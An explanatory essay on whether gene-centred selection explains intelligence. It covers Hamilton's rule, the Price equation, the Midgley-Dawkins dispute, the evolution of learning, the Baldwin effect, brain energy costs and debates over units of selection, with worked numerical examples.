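# Does the pressure to reproduce explain intelligence? Gene-centred accounts and their extension to artificial systems

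## What do "gene-centred view" and "reproductive imperative" mean?

The gene-centred view of evolution holds that an adaptation is best explained by how it helps the genes that produce it get copied. An adaptation is a trait that spread because of something it does, as eyes spread because they let animals see. On this view, eyes are common because genes that help build them got into more bodies over the generations than rival versions did. The same reasoning applies to brains. If animals that learn where food is leave more descendants than animals that do not, genes that help build a learning brain will become more common, and eventually nearly every member of the species will have such a brain.

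The gene-centred view took shape in the 1960s through the biologists W. D. Hamilton's work on altruism among relatives and George Williams's work on adaptation. Richard Dawkins's book *The Selfish Gene* (1976) made it widely known. "Reproductive imperative" is a looser phrase for the selection pressure all three described, which favours whatever leaves more gene copies. It does not imply that any gene or animal wants to reproduce.

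### Genes, alleles and the three conditions for selection

A gene, in the ordinary sense, is a stretch of DNA that affects how an organism develops, usually through a protein. Many genes exist in more than one version, called alleles, which can occupy the same place on a chromosome. Heredity is the tendency of offspring to resemble their parents. Much of it comes from the DNA that parents pass on.

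For natural selection itself, the summary that Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, thought perhaps the most commonly cited is that of the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. Individuals in a population differ in body or behaviour (variation).
2. Individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction).
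3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).

While all three conditions hold, the population will change. None of them requires DNA, and Lewontin pointed out that inheritance through culture would serve as well. Selection doesn't need scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are under selection if one divides faster than the other. Lewontin also described test-tube experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues mixed RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced variants, one of which resisted a chemical that slows the copying. Both the variant and the original doubled every minute without the chemical, but when it was present the variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. So even molecules outside a cell can meet the conditions,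 as long as something copies them.

Selection for a trait changes later generations only if genes influence that trait. *In Defence of Selfish Genes* (Dawkins, 1981) gives the example of a prey species in which fast runners escape predators but their speed has no genetic basis. Most survivors in each generation will be fast runners, but the next generation will be no faster.

### The Price equation

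George Price's equation, from the early 1970s, puts the same conditions into numbers. In the form that Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives, with lighter notation, it reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(f/f̄, z) + Σ sₙ(z′ₙ − zₙ)

Here z is any measurable trait, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next. Fitness, f, here means the number of offspring, and f̄ is its average. The letter n labels the types in the population, sₙ is the share type n would have after selection if offspring were exact copies, and z′ₙ is the average trait value among that type's offspring.

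The covariance measures selection, which is how strongly the trait is associated with having more offspring than average. The sum measures transmission, which is how much offspring differ from their parents in the trait, with more weight on parents who have more offspring. Harris calls the sum the mutation term because mutation is the only source of these differences in his model.

Suppose half of a population scores 10 on a problem-solving test and has three offspring each, while the other half scores 6 and has one each. The average score is 8. Three quarters of the offspring come from the high scorers, so if offspring match their parents exactly, the new average is 9. The covariance is 1 and the transmission term is zero. If the high scorers' offspring average only 9, the transmission term is −0.75 and the gain shrinks to 0.25. If all offspring average 8 whoever their parents were, as with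 Dawkins's fast runners, the transmission term is −1 and cancels the effect of selection.

The equation does not guarantee improvement. When z is fitness itself and there is no mutation, the change in average fitness equals the variance in fitness divided by its mean, which is never negative, so average fitness cannot fall. Harris shows that it can fall with enough mutation. The equation also describes associations without identifying their causes. A positive covariance between problem-solving and number of offspring does not show that solving problems caused the extra offspring, since both might result from good health.

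### Hamilton's rule

Counting copies of a gene and counting an individual's own offspring give different answers about altruism. Animals sometimes help others in ways that harm themselves, but the mathematical models available before the 1960s could explain almost no traits that on average harm their bearers, except parental care. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, started by asking why parental care was an exception. A gene that makes parents care for their young spreads because each offspring has a one-half chance of carrying a copy. But a full sibling has the same chance, a half-sibling has a one-quarter chance, and a cousin has a one-eighth chance.

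Frank (2013) writes Hamilton's rule as rB − C > 0. Selection favours helping when the helper's relatedness to the recipient (r) times the benefit to the recipient (B) exceeds the cost to the helper (C).

A gene might incline a bird to help at its sister's nest, so that the bird raises one chick fewer and the sister raises three more. For full siblings r is 1/2, so rB is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1, and the gene spreads. Counting copies gives the same result. The missing chick would have carried the gene with probability 1/2, whereas each of the sister's extra chicks carries it with probability 1/4, so an average loss of 1/2 a copy is outweighed by a gain of 3/4. With a half-sister, rB drops to 0.75 and the gene becomes less common. A cousin would have to gain more than eight chicks for each one the helper gave up. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour.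 II*, put this threshold in words: the relative must gain more than 1/r units of fitness for every unit the altruist loses.

In Hamilton's mathematics, each benefit to a relative has two parts. A fraction r goes to genes that both relatives inherited from a recent common ancestor. The rest goes to genes that the recipient carries in the same proportions as the population at large, and extra copies of those leave the proportions unchanged. This is why r is not close to 1 for everybody, even though members of a species share most of their DNA.

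From this Hamilton defined inclusive fitness. An individual's inclusive fitness is the number of adult offspring it produces, excluding the effects of neighbours' help or harm, plus its own effects on its neighbours' reproduction, each multiplied by relatedness. In his model, selection tends to increase inclusive fitness, much as it increases ordinary fitness in the older models. The model assumed random mating and organisms that breed once and then die, and Hamilton described his general principle as unrigorous.

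### Replicators and vehicles

Inclusive fitness is still a property of individuals. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), Williams gave the reason for shifting attention to genes. An organism dies, and sexual reproduction breaks up its combination of genes, so neither lasts long enough for selection to build on. But the information in a short stretch of DNA can last through a very long line of copies. Following Williams, Dawkins defined a gene as any portion of a chromosome that could survive for enough generations to serve as a unit of selection. He accepted that this definition sets no exact length.

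He later preferred the more general word "replicator" for the thing whose copies selection increases or reduces. A vehicle is a body or other system that carries replicators and whose actions affect their copying. A deer, for example, is a vehicle for its genes, which are replicators. The philosopher David Hull would call the deer an "interactor", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*. Selection works through vehicles, since a gene gains or loses copies through its effects on bodies. Biologists still dispute whether the gene is the right unit for explaining the result.

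Dawkins explained that when geneticists call a gene "for" a trait, they mean only that, in a normal environment and among the usual other genes, individuals with one allele differ in that trait from individuals with another. If an allele reliably caused a brain lesion that left people unable to read, the ordinary allele at the same place would count as a gene for reading, even though reading is learned and a vast number of other genes help build the brain that learns it. Dawkins knew of no such allele. He compared the genome to a recipe, in which changing one word can change the whole cake even though no crumb corresponds to any single word.

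The gene-centred account of intelligence requires that, at some time in the past, genetic differences affected how well animals solved problems, and that these differences in problem-solving affected reproduction. It does not require an intelligence gene in the popular sense.

### Why "selfish" and "imperative" are shorthand

In 1979 the British philosopher Mary Midgley, in *Gene-juggling*, attacked the vocabulary of *The Selfish Gene*. "Genes cannot be selfish or unselfish, any more than atoms can be jealous", she began. Her better argument was that a metaphor becomes a usable scientific model only after somebody removes the implications that don't apply. Biologists speak of "mechanisms" in the body, for instance, but no longer imply that a mechanism has an inventor. With selfish genes, the implication to remove is conscious motive. Midgley charged that Dawkins disowned this implication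 whenever he was challenged but kept relying on it, because he could not get from selfish genes to selfish people without it. She quoted his call to teach generosity "because we are born selfish".

Dawkins replied angrily in 1981 that he had not been using a metaphor. He had defined altruism by its effects. An entity behaves altruistically if it raises another's chances of survival at the expense of its own, and selfishly if it does the reverse. Under this definition, an oak tree that grew fewer leaves than was best for it, and so spared nearby saplings, would be an altruist, even though nobody supposes it has feelings about them.

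He also denied that the theory needs animals to calculate. Small cleaner fish pick parasites off larger fish, which could eat the cleaners afterwards but usually do not. Both kinds return to the same spots, so a large fish that spares its cleaner can use it again, and under those conditions selection favours sparing it. A biologist may work out the odds, but the fish does not need to, just as a man can catch a ball without solving the equations for its flight.

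The definition answers the charge that "selfish gene" is nonsense, but it does much less to defend "born selfish". Dawkins replied that his remarks about ruthless competition described genes, not people, and that selfish genes would not imply selfish people in any case. That is correct. A gene that is selfish in his sense can spread by making a mother devoted to her young. But this is also a reason not to have written "born selfish", and his reply does not address that phrase.

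"Imperative" is also misleading if taken literally, because an imperative is a command and nobody gives one here. Some alleles left more copies than others, and the organisms alive today carry the alleles that did. Midgley argued that having the greatest genetic fitness is the same thing as being selected, so it cannot be the aim of selection. She was right that selection has no aim. But fitness is not an empty notion if it means expected success in leaving copies or offspring relative to others in the population, because an animal with excellent prospects may still die in a rockfall before it breeds.

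### Ultimate and proximate explanation

Midgley and Dawkins disagreed partly because they were answering different questions. Midgley said that social animals help one another out of liking and affection. Dawkins said that genes for such help spread because of its consequences. Both claims can be true, because Dawkins's is an ultimate explanation, about why selection favoured a trait, and Midgley's is a proximate explanation, about how the trait works in the living animal.

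Herring gulls show the difference between proximate and ultimate explanations. Hamilton reported that when the ethologist Niko Tinbergen placed strange chicks among a gull's own, the parents accepted them for two or three days after hatching but drove them away by the end of the first week. The proximate explanation is that parents learn to recognise their own young. Hamilton's ultimate explanation was that chicks begin to wander at about that age, so a parent that could not recognise its own would end up caring for chicks with unrelated genes. Two species of tern fit this explanation. Noddies, which nest in trees, never learn to recognise their young, while sooty terns, which nest on the ground, do so within four days. Hamilton listed emperor penguins as an anomaly because those that have lost a chick are eager to foster another's.

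The gull can learn which chicks are its own, and it tends to feed them. It does not have to care about genes to do this. An ultimate explanation therefore never shows, by itself, what an animal wants or feels.

The gull's learning is an example of cognition, which means acquiring, processing, storing and using information. Intelligence is a narrower notion, which means flexible problem-solving across many situations. A gull that can tell its chicks apart has a good solution to one problem, but may not be able to solve a new one. The gene-centred account explains the gull easily because the problem, the benefit and the relatives are all easy to identify. It is harder to establish whether the account can also explain minds that reason about matters their ancestors never met. It is also harder to establish how much of the evidence from animals and people, and which of the objections, count against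 the account, and whether it applies to machines, some of which solve problems although they have no parents.

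## How could selection on genes produce a brain that learns and reasons?

Dawkins's answer in *The Selfish Gene* starts from the fact that genes act too slowly to steer an animal's movements directly. They act mainly through proteins, and building an embryo can take months, whereas a gazelle may have less than a second to react to a cheetah. Some genes in nerve cells switch on within minutes of an experience, but even that is far too slow. So genes affect behaviour mostly through what they helped to build beforehand. Selection can favour genes that help to build a nervous system that reacts well without further instructions.

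Dawkins borrowed a comparison from *A for Andromeda*, a science-fiction story by Fred Hoyle and John Elliot. Its aliens live 200 light years away and would have to wait 400 years for the answer to a question, so they broadcast instructions for building a computer that can act for them on Earth.

He also compared genes to someone who programs a computer to play chess. There are too many positions for the programmer to list the right move for each, and the programmer cannot help once the game has started. But the programmer can give the computer the rules, general advice about good play and a way of comparing moves. The computer then plays on its own, and may play better than the programmer would. In the same way, genes help build a brain before it has to act, and have little control over its particular decisions.

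A chess programmer knows what chess is and plans ahead, but nobody planned brains. Selection could only preserve variants that had already appeared and helped their bearers. The chess comparison therefore explains why a brain that acts on its own would be useful, but not how one could arise in small steps.

### Rewards, learning and simulation

Inherited traits are useful as long as the future resembles the past. White fur, for example, helps polar bears as long as the Arctic stays white. But many things that matter to an animal, such as where this year's food is, change too quickly for genes to specify them. Dawkins proposed that genes help to build a capacity to learn, together with an inborn list of rewards, such as sweet tastes and warmth, and punishments, such as pain and nausea. An animal that repeats whatever led to a reward can acquire useful habits that no gene specifies.

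In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman used a computer simulation to show how selection could shape what a learner treats as good or bad. Their simulated creatures lived among food, obstacles and carnivores, and each had two small neural networks. One network chose actions, and the other rated the creature's situation as good or bad. The first network learned from these ratings. Simulated genes fixed the rating network for life, but set only the starting state of the action network. Nothing in the environment labelled food as good or carnivores as bad. A creature whose rating network favoured carnivores would learn to approach them and be eaten. Over many generations, selection left creatures whose ratings were a better guide to survival.

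Selection can also affect what an animal learns easily. Rats readily associate a taste, but not a light or a sound, with later nausea, and in nature taste is a much better clue to which food was bad. Biologists call this prepared learning. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* extends the idea to how fast animals learn and how long they remember. Two species might share the same learning mechanism and differ only in how quickly their associations strengthen and fade. Selection can adjust these rates a little at a time, without producing a new kind of brain at each step.

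Learning by trial and error is dangerous because some errors are fatal. Dawkins argued that animals able to simulate the outcome of an action before trying it would have an advantage over animals that could learn only from real attempts. A monkey deciding whether to jump to a distant branch could imagine falling and stay where it is. To do this, it needs a model of how the world responds to its actions, and it needs to judge imagined outcomes by the same likes and dislikes as real ones.

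Simulation is at least a modest form of reasoning, since the animal works out the consequences of something it has never done. It could also help a brain deal with problems that its ancestors never met, because a model of how branches bend, or of how rivals react to threats, will often work in new situations. But simulation is useful only if the model is accurate enough to justify the time spent on it, and Dawkins's argument does not establish which animals have such models.

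### The brain as an agent of the genes

Daeyeol Lee, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, describes this arrangement in his book *Birth of Intelligence* as one between a principal, the genes, and an agent, the brain. Economists use these terms for someone who delegates a task and whoever carries it out. The agent often knows more than the principal and may want different things, as a hired manager may want different things from the owner of a firm.

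*AI must have its own goals to be truly intelligent* (The Next Web, 2021) describes Lee's account, which starts with organisms that have no brain. A plant grows towards light through fixed responses, which improve only over generations. A brain adds a faster process by letting an animal change its behaviour within its own life. The genes lose some control as a result, because a brain can pursue rewards that don't help copy them, as in addiction. But a brain cannot copy itself, so if its choices keep its genes from being passed on, brains of that kind die out.

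The economic comparison describes delegation well but supervision poorly. An owner who notices that a manager is cheating can rewrite the contract. Genes cannot detect when an animal's inborn rewards stop promoting reproduction, nor can they revise those rewards. The rewards are corrected only if animals with different ones happen to exist and leave more offspring, which may take many generations or never happen.

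Lee also defines intelligence as life's ability to solve complex problems in varied environments "for its self-replication". This definition counts bacteria and trees as intelligent and links intelligence to reproduction by definition. It is therefore not evidence that reproduction explains intelligence in the narrower sense of flexible problem-solving. Lee draws conclusions about machines from the definition, but the account of brains as agents does not depend on it.

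### When does learning beat a fixed response?

Learners start out ignorant, make mistakes and need extra nerve tissue, so learning is not always worth having. Suppose an animal eats ten meals in its life and chooses between red and blue berries each time. One colour gives one unit of food and the other gives nothing. Some animals have an innate rule to eat red. Others learn by guessing at the first meal and then choosing whichever colour the previous meal showed to be nourishing. Their extra tissue uses up one unit of food over each animal's life.

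| Environment | Innate rule | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Red is always nourishing | 10 | 0.5 + 9 − 1 = 8.5 |
| A coin toss picks the nourishing colour once per generation | 10 or 0, average 5 | 0.5 + 9 − 1 = 8.5 |
| A coin toss picks the nourishing colour at every meal | 5 | 5 − 1 = 4 |

Learning is better than an innate rule only when events change between generations but are regular within each one. If nothing ever changes, the innate rule gets the same answer without the drawbacks of learning, and if everything changes all the time, experience is worthless. According to *On the Evolution of Learning*, the biologist David Stephens reached this conclusion in 1991.

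In the second environment, the average of 5 overstates how well the innate rule does, because numbers of offspring multiply from one generation to the next. A family of red-eaters with no other food would die out the first time blue was the nourishing colour. A family can also survive without learning if its members eat different colours. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model a population in which individuals choose between two actions, and only those whose action suits that generation's conditions reproduce. Without learning, a family line grows fastest in the long run if the share of its members choosing each action equals the probability that the action succeeds. In the berry example, half would eat red and half would eat blue. The family would average 5 in every generation and survive, although it would get less food than the learners.

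Evidence from real animals is limited. Dunlap and Stephens wrote in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (2009) that biologists had few hard facts about how learning evolves. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo described one difficulty in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* (2019): comparisons between species rest on assumptions about their evolutionary past that researchers often cannot check.

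Fruit flies breed fast enough for researchers to avoid this problem by creating the environment themselves. In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2014) describe keeping populations of flies for 40 generations in environments where colours and odours could signal quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid. They varied how reliable each kind of signal was. Dunlap told her university (UMSL, 2014) that some populations evolved to learn about odour better than colour and others the reverse, as the pair's mathematical model had predicted.

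This fly experiment is good evidence that selection can shape learning and that the reliability of experience matters. But it compared what flies learned about two kinds of signal, so it does not show that learning requires conditions to change between generations.

Dridi and Lehmann (2015), in *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning*, argue that learning does not require such change. They point out that in most earlier models, an animal that cannot learn can perform only one action throughout its life, whereas real animals have many innate responses, such as fleeing from predators and approaching food. In their model, each animal can remember a limited number of responses, and selection determines how many of them are innate. Innate responses are always correct. The animal can fill the remaining memory by learning, but it forgets responses that it has not used recently.

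Some illustrative numbers show how their argument works. Suppose that an animal can store ten responses at a time, and that a correct response scores 1, a learned response scores 0.9 on average and a guess scores 0.5. If the animal meets only ten kinds of challenge in its life, ten innate responses give a perfect score. If it meets 100 kinds equally often, ten innate responses cover only a tenth of its encounters, and its average score is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. If it instead learns all its responses, and similar challenges come close enough together that it remembers a response four times out of five, its average score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Learning scores higher even if every generation meets the same 100 challenges.

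The argument assumes that innate and learned responses compete for the same limited space. It would be weaker if one innate rule, such as fleeing from anything large that approaches quickly, could cover many challenges. Predictability is also still necessary, because a learned response is useless if the animal never meets the same challenge again. Still, complexity is a more promising explanation of intelligence than changing berries are, because intelligence means solving many different problems.

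### How can learning guide evolution?

The comparisons so far assume that learners already exist for selection to favour. But a brain has many parts that work together, and selection cannot easily assemble a combination whose parts are useless on their own. In 1896, James Mark Baldwin and Conwy Lloyd Morgan suggested that learning could help evolution find such combinations, which biologists now call the Baldwin effect. Learning changes which genes help an animal reproduce, and ordinary selection then favours those genes. This does not require offspring to inherit what their parents learned.

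Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, demonstrated the effect in a deliberately extreme simulation. Each organism had a neural network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each connection. Allele 1 made the connection present, allele 0 made it absent, and a third allele, written as a question mark, put in a switch that the organism could set during its life. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible networks improved fitness. Every other network was equally useless, even if it was wrong in only one place.

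The organisms learned by trying random settings of their switches, stopping if they found the good network. Those that found it sooner had higher fitness. They passed on their genes, including the question marks, but not the settings they had found.

Without learning, an organism with 19 correct genes is no better off than one with none, so selection cannot favour a partly correct set of the 20 genes. With learning, an organism with ten correct genes and ten switches has to search only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, settings. A thousand random tries would find the right one about 62% of the time. An organism with 15 correct genes and five switches has only 32 settings to search and will almost certainly succeed quickly. Each additional correct gene therefore improves the organism's chances. Houghton (2024) explains in *Cooperation as well as learning* that learning gives value to an incomplete set of genes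 that would otherwise be useless.

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, the learners found the good network after far fewer than a million organisms had lived. Evolution without learning never solved the problem. Without learning, even an organism born with all 20 correct genes would on average have had fewer than one offspring with the complete set, because mating would usually have broken up the combination. Learning raised the expected number of good offspring above one. The correct settings did not all become innate, because once only a few switches were left to learning, organisms set them so quickly that replacing them with fixed genes brought little advantage.

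The simulation shows that selection for reproduction can find a complex network that would be almost impossible to find by chance, but not that real brains evolved this way. Hinton and Nowlan chose a problem that is extremely hard for evolution alone to solve, and they accepted that the Baldwin effect is of little interest if useful combinations can improve gradually without learning. They also assumed that an organism can recognise the good network when it finds it. That ability has to evolve first, much like the inborn judgements that Ackley and Littman's creatures had to evolve.

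*Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* also objects that random search is not really learning. This objection is less serious, because a learner that used information from its failures would find good settings faster in most realistic problems and would help selection more.

Experiments on living animals have given mixed results on whether learning speeds up evolution. In *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) selected some fruit flies for laying eggs on a pineapple medium and others for laying them on an orange medium. Some populations had an opportunity to learn which medium to use and others did not. With learning, the innate preference for pineapple changed more, but the innate preference for orange changed less. Learning can slow evolution because flies that learn the right choice may do nearly as well as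 flies born with it, so selection for the innate preference is weak.

### Why don't animals simply maximise fitness?

Like the herring gull, an animal with these mechanisms need not care about its genes. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides described organisms as adaptation executors rather than fitness maximisers. A fitness maximiser would estimate how each possible action affects its expected reproduction and choose the best. An adaptation executor responds to particular cues, using mechanisms it has because they helped its ancestors to reproduce.

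A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size because it has an evolved tendency to feed gaping mouths in its nest. For most of its ancestors, those mouths belonged to their own young, so feeding them helped spread their genes. Feeding a cuckoo doesn't help the warbler's own genes. Dawkins used the similar example of people enjoying saccharin, which contains no sugar, because their liking for sweetness evolved when sweet foods did. Contraception is the best-known case of people satisfying evolved desires without increasing their fitness.

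A brain could not calculate fitness directly because it would lack the necessary information. An animal choosing a mate cannot see how many grandchildren each candidate would give it. The grandchildren arrive long after the choice, and a single life provides too few cases to learn from. Over many generations, however, animals attracted to healthy mates tended to leave more offspring than animals attracted to sick ones, and their descendants inherited the attraction to healthy mates.

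An adaptation executor can be flexible. Tooby and Cosmides believed that the mind contains many specialised mechanisms, but someone can accept their distinction between executing adaptations and maximising fitness without accepting that belief. A person with an ancient liking for honey may invent a way to get it out of a tree that no ancestor ever tried. On this account, selection could produce animals that are very flexible about how they get what they want, but much less flexible about what they find rewarding.

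This idea risks explaining too much. If a behaviour increases fitness, a biologist can call it an adaptation, and if it reduces fitness, they can say the animal is following a cue that used to work. To test such a claim, researchers must name the cue first and then separate it from its usual consequences. Tinbergen did this with oystercatchers, which preferred sitting on an oversized artificial egg to sitting on their own. This behaviour is what we would expect if the birds were attracted to large eggs, and it is hard to explain if they were calculating how many chicks they would have.

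### What does a brain cost?

Brain tissue uses a lot of energy even when an animal is resting. Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler, in *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis* (1995), put the human brain's consumption at 11.2 watts per kilogram, about nine times the body's average of 1.25. A 1.3-kilogram brain therefore uses about 14.6 watts, whereas the same weight of average tissue would use about 1.6. The difference is roughly 270 kilocalories a day, which our ancestors had to find in addition to what the rest of the body needed.

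Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the brain's use of glucose, its main fuel, peaks in childhood at the equivalent of about 66% of the body's resting energy use. They also found that children's bodies grow more slowly when their brains use more glucose. A slowly growing child depends on its parents for longer, which can delay the parents' next child.

Learning can also reduce reproduction. Emilie Snell-Rood and colleagues found that cabbage white butterflies that were better at learning had fewer eggs, and that learning itself could reduce the number of eggs they produced. Researchers have also linked forming long-term memories in fruit flies to shorter lives and fewer offspring.

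A gene-centred explanation of intelligence has to show that the benefits exceeded these costs in the animals concerned. Suppose the energy needed for a slightly larger brain reduces an animal's offspring from 20 to 19. The genes for the larger brain would then spread only if better decisions raised each offspring's chance of surviving to breed by more than a relative 5.3%. The larger brain would waste energy in a species whose offspring mostly die from causes that better decisions can't prevent, such as storms.

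## Are genes the right unit for explaining behaviour?

If animals with larger brains raise more young, and the young resemble their parents, larger brains will spread. This reasoning does not depend on genes, and a biologist could check it by counting animals. Critics of the gene-centred view therefore ask why genes should have a special place in the explanation.

People debating the units of selection have also been arguing about different questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates four: what leaves copies of itself, what interacts with the environment as a whole so that some copies do better than others, what benefits in the long run, and what has the adaptations. In a cheetah, for example, the genes leave copies of themselves, while the whole animal interacts with the environment when it catches a gazelle. Few biologists dispute Williams's point that DNA outlasts bodies.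 Most objections concern what causes some DNA to leave more copies.

### Do gene counts only record what happens to organisms?

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that although all evolution by selection changes how common different genes are, this does not show that genes cause all of it. "Bookkeeping is not causality", he wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1992, reviewing *The Ant and the Peacock*, a defence of gene selection by the philosopher Helena Cronin. The philosopher William Wimsatt had made a similar objection in 1980.

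Gould imagined ten species of cat in two groups of five. The species compete as wholes, and after ten million years the first group is extinct and the second has grown to fifteen species. The overall mix of cat genes has changed a great deal, but competition between species caused the change, not any process at the level of genes. A change in genes, however, need not affect higher levels, since a stretch of DNA can multiply inside an animal's genome without affecting the animal. Because changes at every level show up in the genes, Gould thought genes were useful for recording evolutionary change but misleading as a guide to its causes.

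The cat example is convincing, but ordinary adaptation is different. If a new allele makes cheetahs faster, and faster cheetahs eat better, the allele spreads because of its effect on speed. A cheetah with the old allele would be slower, so the allele isn't merely a record of what happened, like an entry in a ledger.

Gould's other argument is harder to answer. Most traits depend on interactions among genes, so selection on a trait may not divide into separate amounts of selection on each gene. Sober and Lewontin, in *Artifact, Cause and Genic Selection* (1982), made this argument against biologists who thought it simplest to treat all selection as selection on single genes. Their main case was heterozygote advantage, in which individuals with two different alleles of a gene do better than individuals with two of the same. In the standard example, two copies of the sickle allele cause sickle-cell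 disease, a severe blood disease, but one copy gives some protection against malaria. The table uses invented survival rates for 1,000 babies born where malaria is common.

| Alleles | Babies | Chance of surviving to breed | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary | 640 | 80% | 512 |
| One ordinary, one sickle | 320 | 100% | 320 |
| Two sickle | 40 | 20% | 8 |

The babies carry 400 sickle alleles out of 2,000, and the survivors carry 336 out of 1,680, so the share is 20% in both groups. Each allele has lost 16% of its copies, so someone who looked only at the average success of each allele would find no selection. Yet 160 people have died, and who died depended heavily on their genes. The sickle allele also has no single effect that selection could favour or oppose, since it protects people who have one copy and harms people who have two.

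Dawkins replied that a gene's environment includes the other genes in the body. The philosophers Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher developed this reply in *The Return of the Gene* (1988). When the partner allele is ordinary, a sickle allele always survives and an ordinary one survives 80% of the time. When the partner is a sickle allele, an ordinary allele always survives and a sickle allele survives only 20% of the time. Selection is strong in both environments but favours opposite alleles, and the two effects cancel when sickle alleles make up 20% of the total. At 5%, most sickle alleles would have ordinary partners, so they would survive 96% of the time, against 81% for ordinary alleles, and become more common. At 50%, they would survive 60% of the time, against 90% for ordinary alleles, and become rarer.

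This reply gets the numbers right and explains why neither allele disappears. In *Why the Gene Will Not Return*, Lloyd (2005) denied that such accounts independently explain what causes selection. To sort the alleles into two environments, a biologist must already know which alleles share a body and how well bodies with each pair survive malaria. I think this objection succeeds against the claim that only genes cause evolution, but it does not show that the gene-centred description is false or useless.

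Dawkins had already given up exclusive claims of that kind in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), where he presented selection among genes and selection among organisms as two ways of seeing the same process. Gould called this a "fatal concession". A letter to The New York Review of Books replied that Dawkins regarded the book as a more radical extension of his theory, not a retreat. Even if two descriptions are equally correct, one may lead biologists to notice things the other would not.

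### Does selection also act on groups?

In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson argued in *Nature* that biologists did not need inclusive fitness theory to explain insect colonies with sterile workers. They claimed the theory held only under narrow assumptions and added nothing to ordinary models of selection. In their account, such colonies begin when parents build a nest worth defending and a mutation keeps the offspring from leaving, and selection among colonies then shapes the workers' behaviour.

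The following year, more than 130 biologists signed a reply denying that inclusive fitness needed the narrow assumptions and pointing to its record of successful predictions about social insects. In honeybees, for example, a queen mates with many males, so most workers in a hive are half-sisters. Because males develop from unfertilised eggs, a worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/4, but to a half-sister's sons only 1/8. Inclusive fitness therefore predicts that workers will prevent one another from raising sons, and they do eat eggs that other workers lay. Selection among colonies could favour the same behaviour if competition over egg-laying wastes workers' effort. But Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks found in 2006 that this policing is more common in species where workers are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, a pattern that relatedness explains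 more directly.

The signatories outnumbered their opponents by more than 40 to one, but that does not settle whether the two approaches conflict. A small example suggests that they often do not. Suppose 20 animals live in two groups of ten, and each would normally have ten offspring. An altruist gives up one of its own ten offspring, and its work produces five extra offspring, shared equally among all ten members of its group, including itself.

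| | Group with 8 altruists | Group with 2 altruists | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring per altruist | 13 | 10 | 12.4 |
| Offspring per non-altruist | 14 | 11 | 11.6 |
| Altruists before | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Altruists after | 78.8% | 18.5% | 51.7% |

Altruists do worse than their neighbours in both groups, yet they become more common overall because the group with more altruists produces more offspring. A supporter of group selection would say that selection between groups has outweighed selection within them. If the groups never mixed, altruism would eventually disappear from each. It can last only if new groups keep forming in which altruists are concentrated.

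Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. The average altruist lives in a group that is 68% altruists, while the average non-altruist lives in one that is 32% altruists. Modern versions of the rule define relatedness broadly, as how much more likely the recipients of help are to carry an allele if the helper carries it. Here relatedness is 0.36, the difference between the two proportions. Multiplying it by the benefit of 5 gives 1.8, which exceeds the cost of 1 by 0.8, the same as the difference between the altruists' average of 12.4 offspring and the non-altruists' 11.6.

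In 2010, the philosopher Samir Okasha urged both sides to stop treating such equivalent calculations as rival theories. Jonathan Birch, also a philosopher, accepts the equivalence in *The Philosophy of Social Evolution* (2017) but argues that populations can still differ in ways that matter. He treats the difference as a matter of degree, with selection looking more like group selection when animals live in sharply separate groups and more like kin selection when relatives help each other without forming such groups.

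The equivalence has a drawback for defenders of Hamilton's rule. When researchers use the rule in its most general form, they calculate the costs and benefits from the same data on reproduction that the rule is supposed to explain, so it cannot turn out false. The rule makes predictions only if they can estimate the costs and benefits beforehand, and the example assumes these values.

### Do animals inherit more than genes?

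Developmental systems theory, which Susan Oyama set out in *The Ontogeny of Information* (1985), rejects the idea that genes contain a programme for an organism while everything else merely supplies materials. Offspring also inherit resources such as nests, food, parental care and useful microbes, many of which they need to develop normally. Mallard ducklings, for example, prefer their own species' maternal call as soon as they hatch, but this seemingly instinctive preference depends on what they hear in the egg. When the psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb prevented duck embryos from hearing their own calls and those of their siblings, they lost the preference for a mallard's call over a chicken's.

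This is a good reason not to equate "innate" with "independent of experience". It is a weaker objection to the gene-centred view, because Dawkins's definition of a gene "for" a trait already assumes a normal environment, which for nearly every duck embryo includes hearing itself. If two ducklings hear the same calls but respond differently because of their alleles, selection can act on those alleles.

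Differences that pass between generations without genes are a more serious challenge. Some rat mothers lick and groom their pups much more than others, and their daughters tend to do the same. In 1999 Darlene Francis, Michael Meaney and colleagues moved newborn pups between the two kinds of mother. Females born to mothers that licked little but raised by mothers that licked a lot grew up to lick their own pups a lot. The resemblance between mothers and the daughters they raised met Lewontin's condition of heredity, although genes did not produce it.

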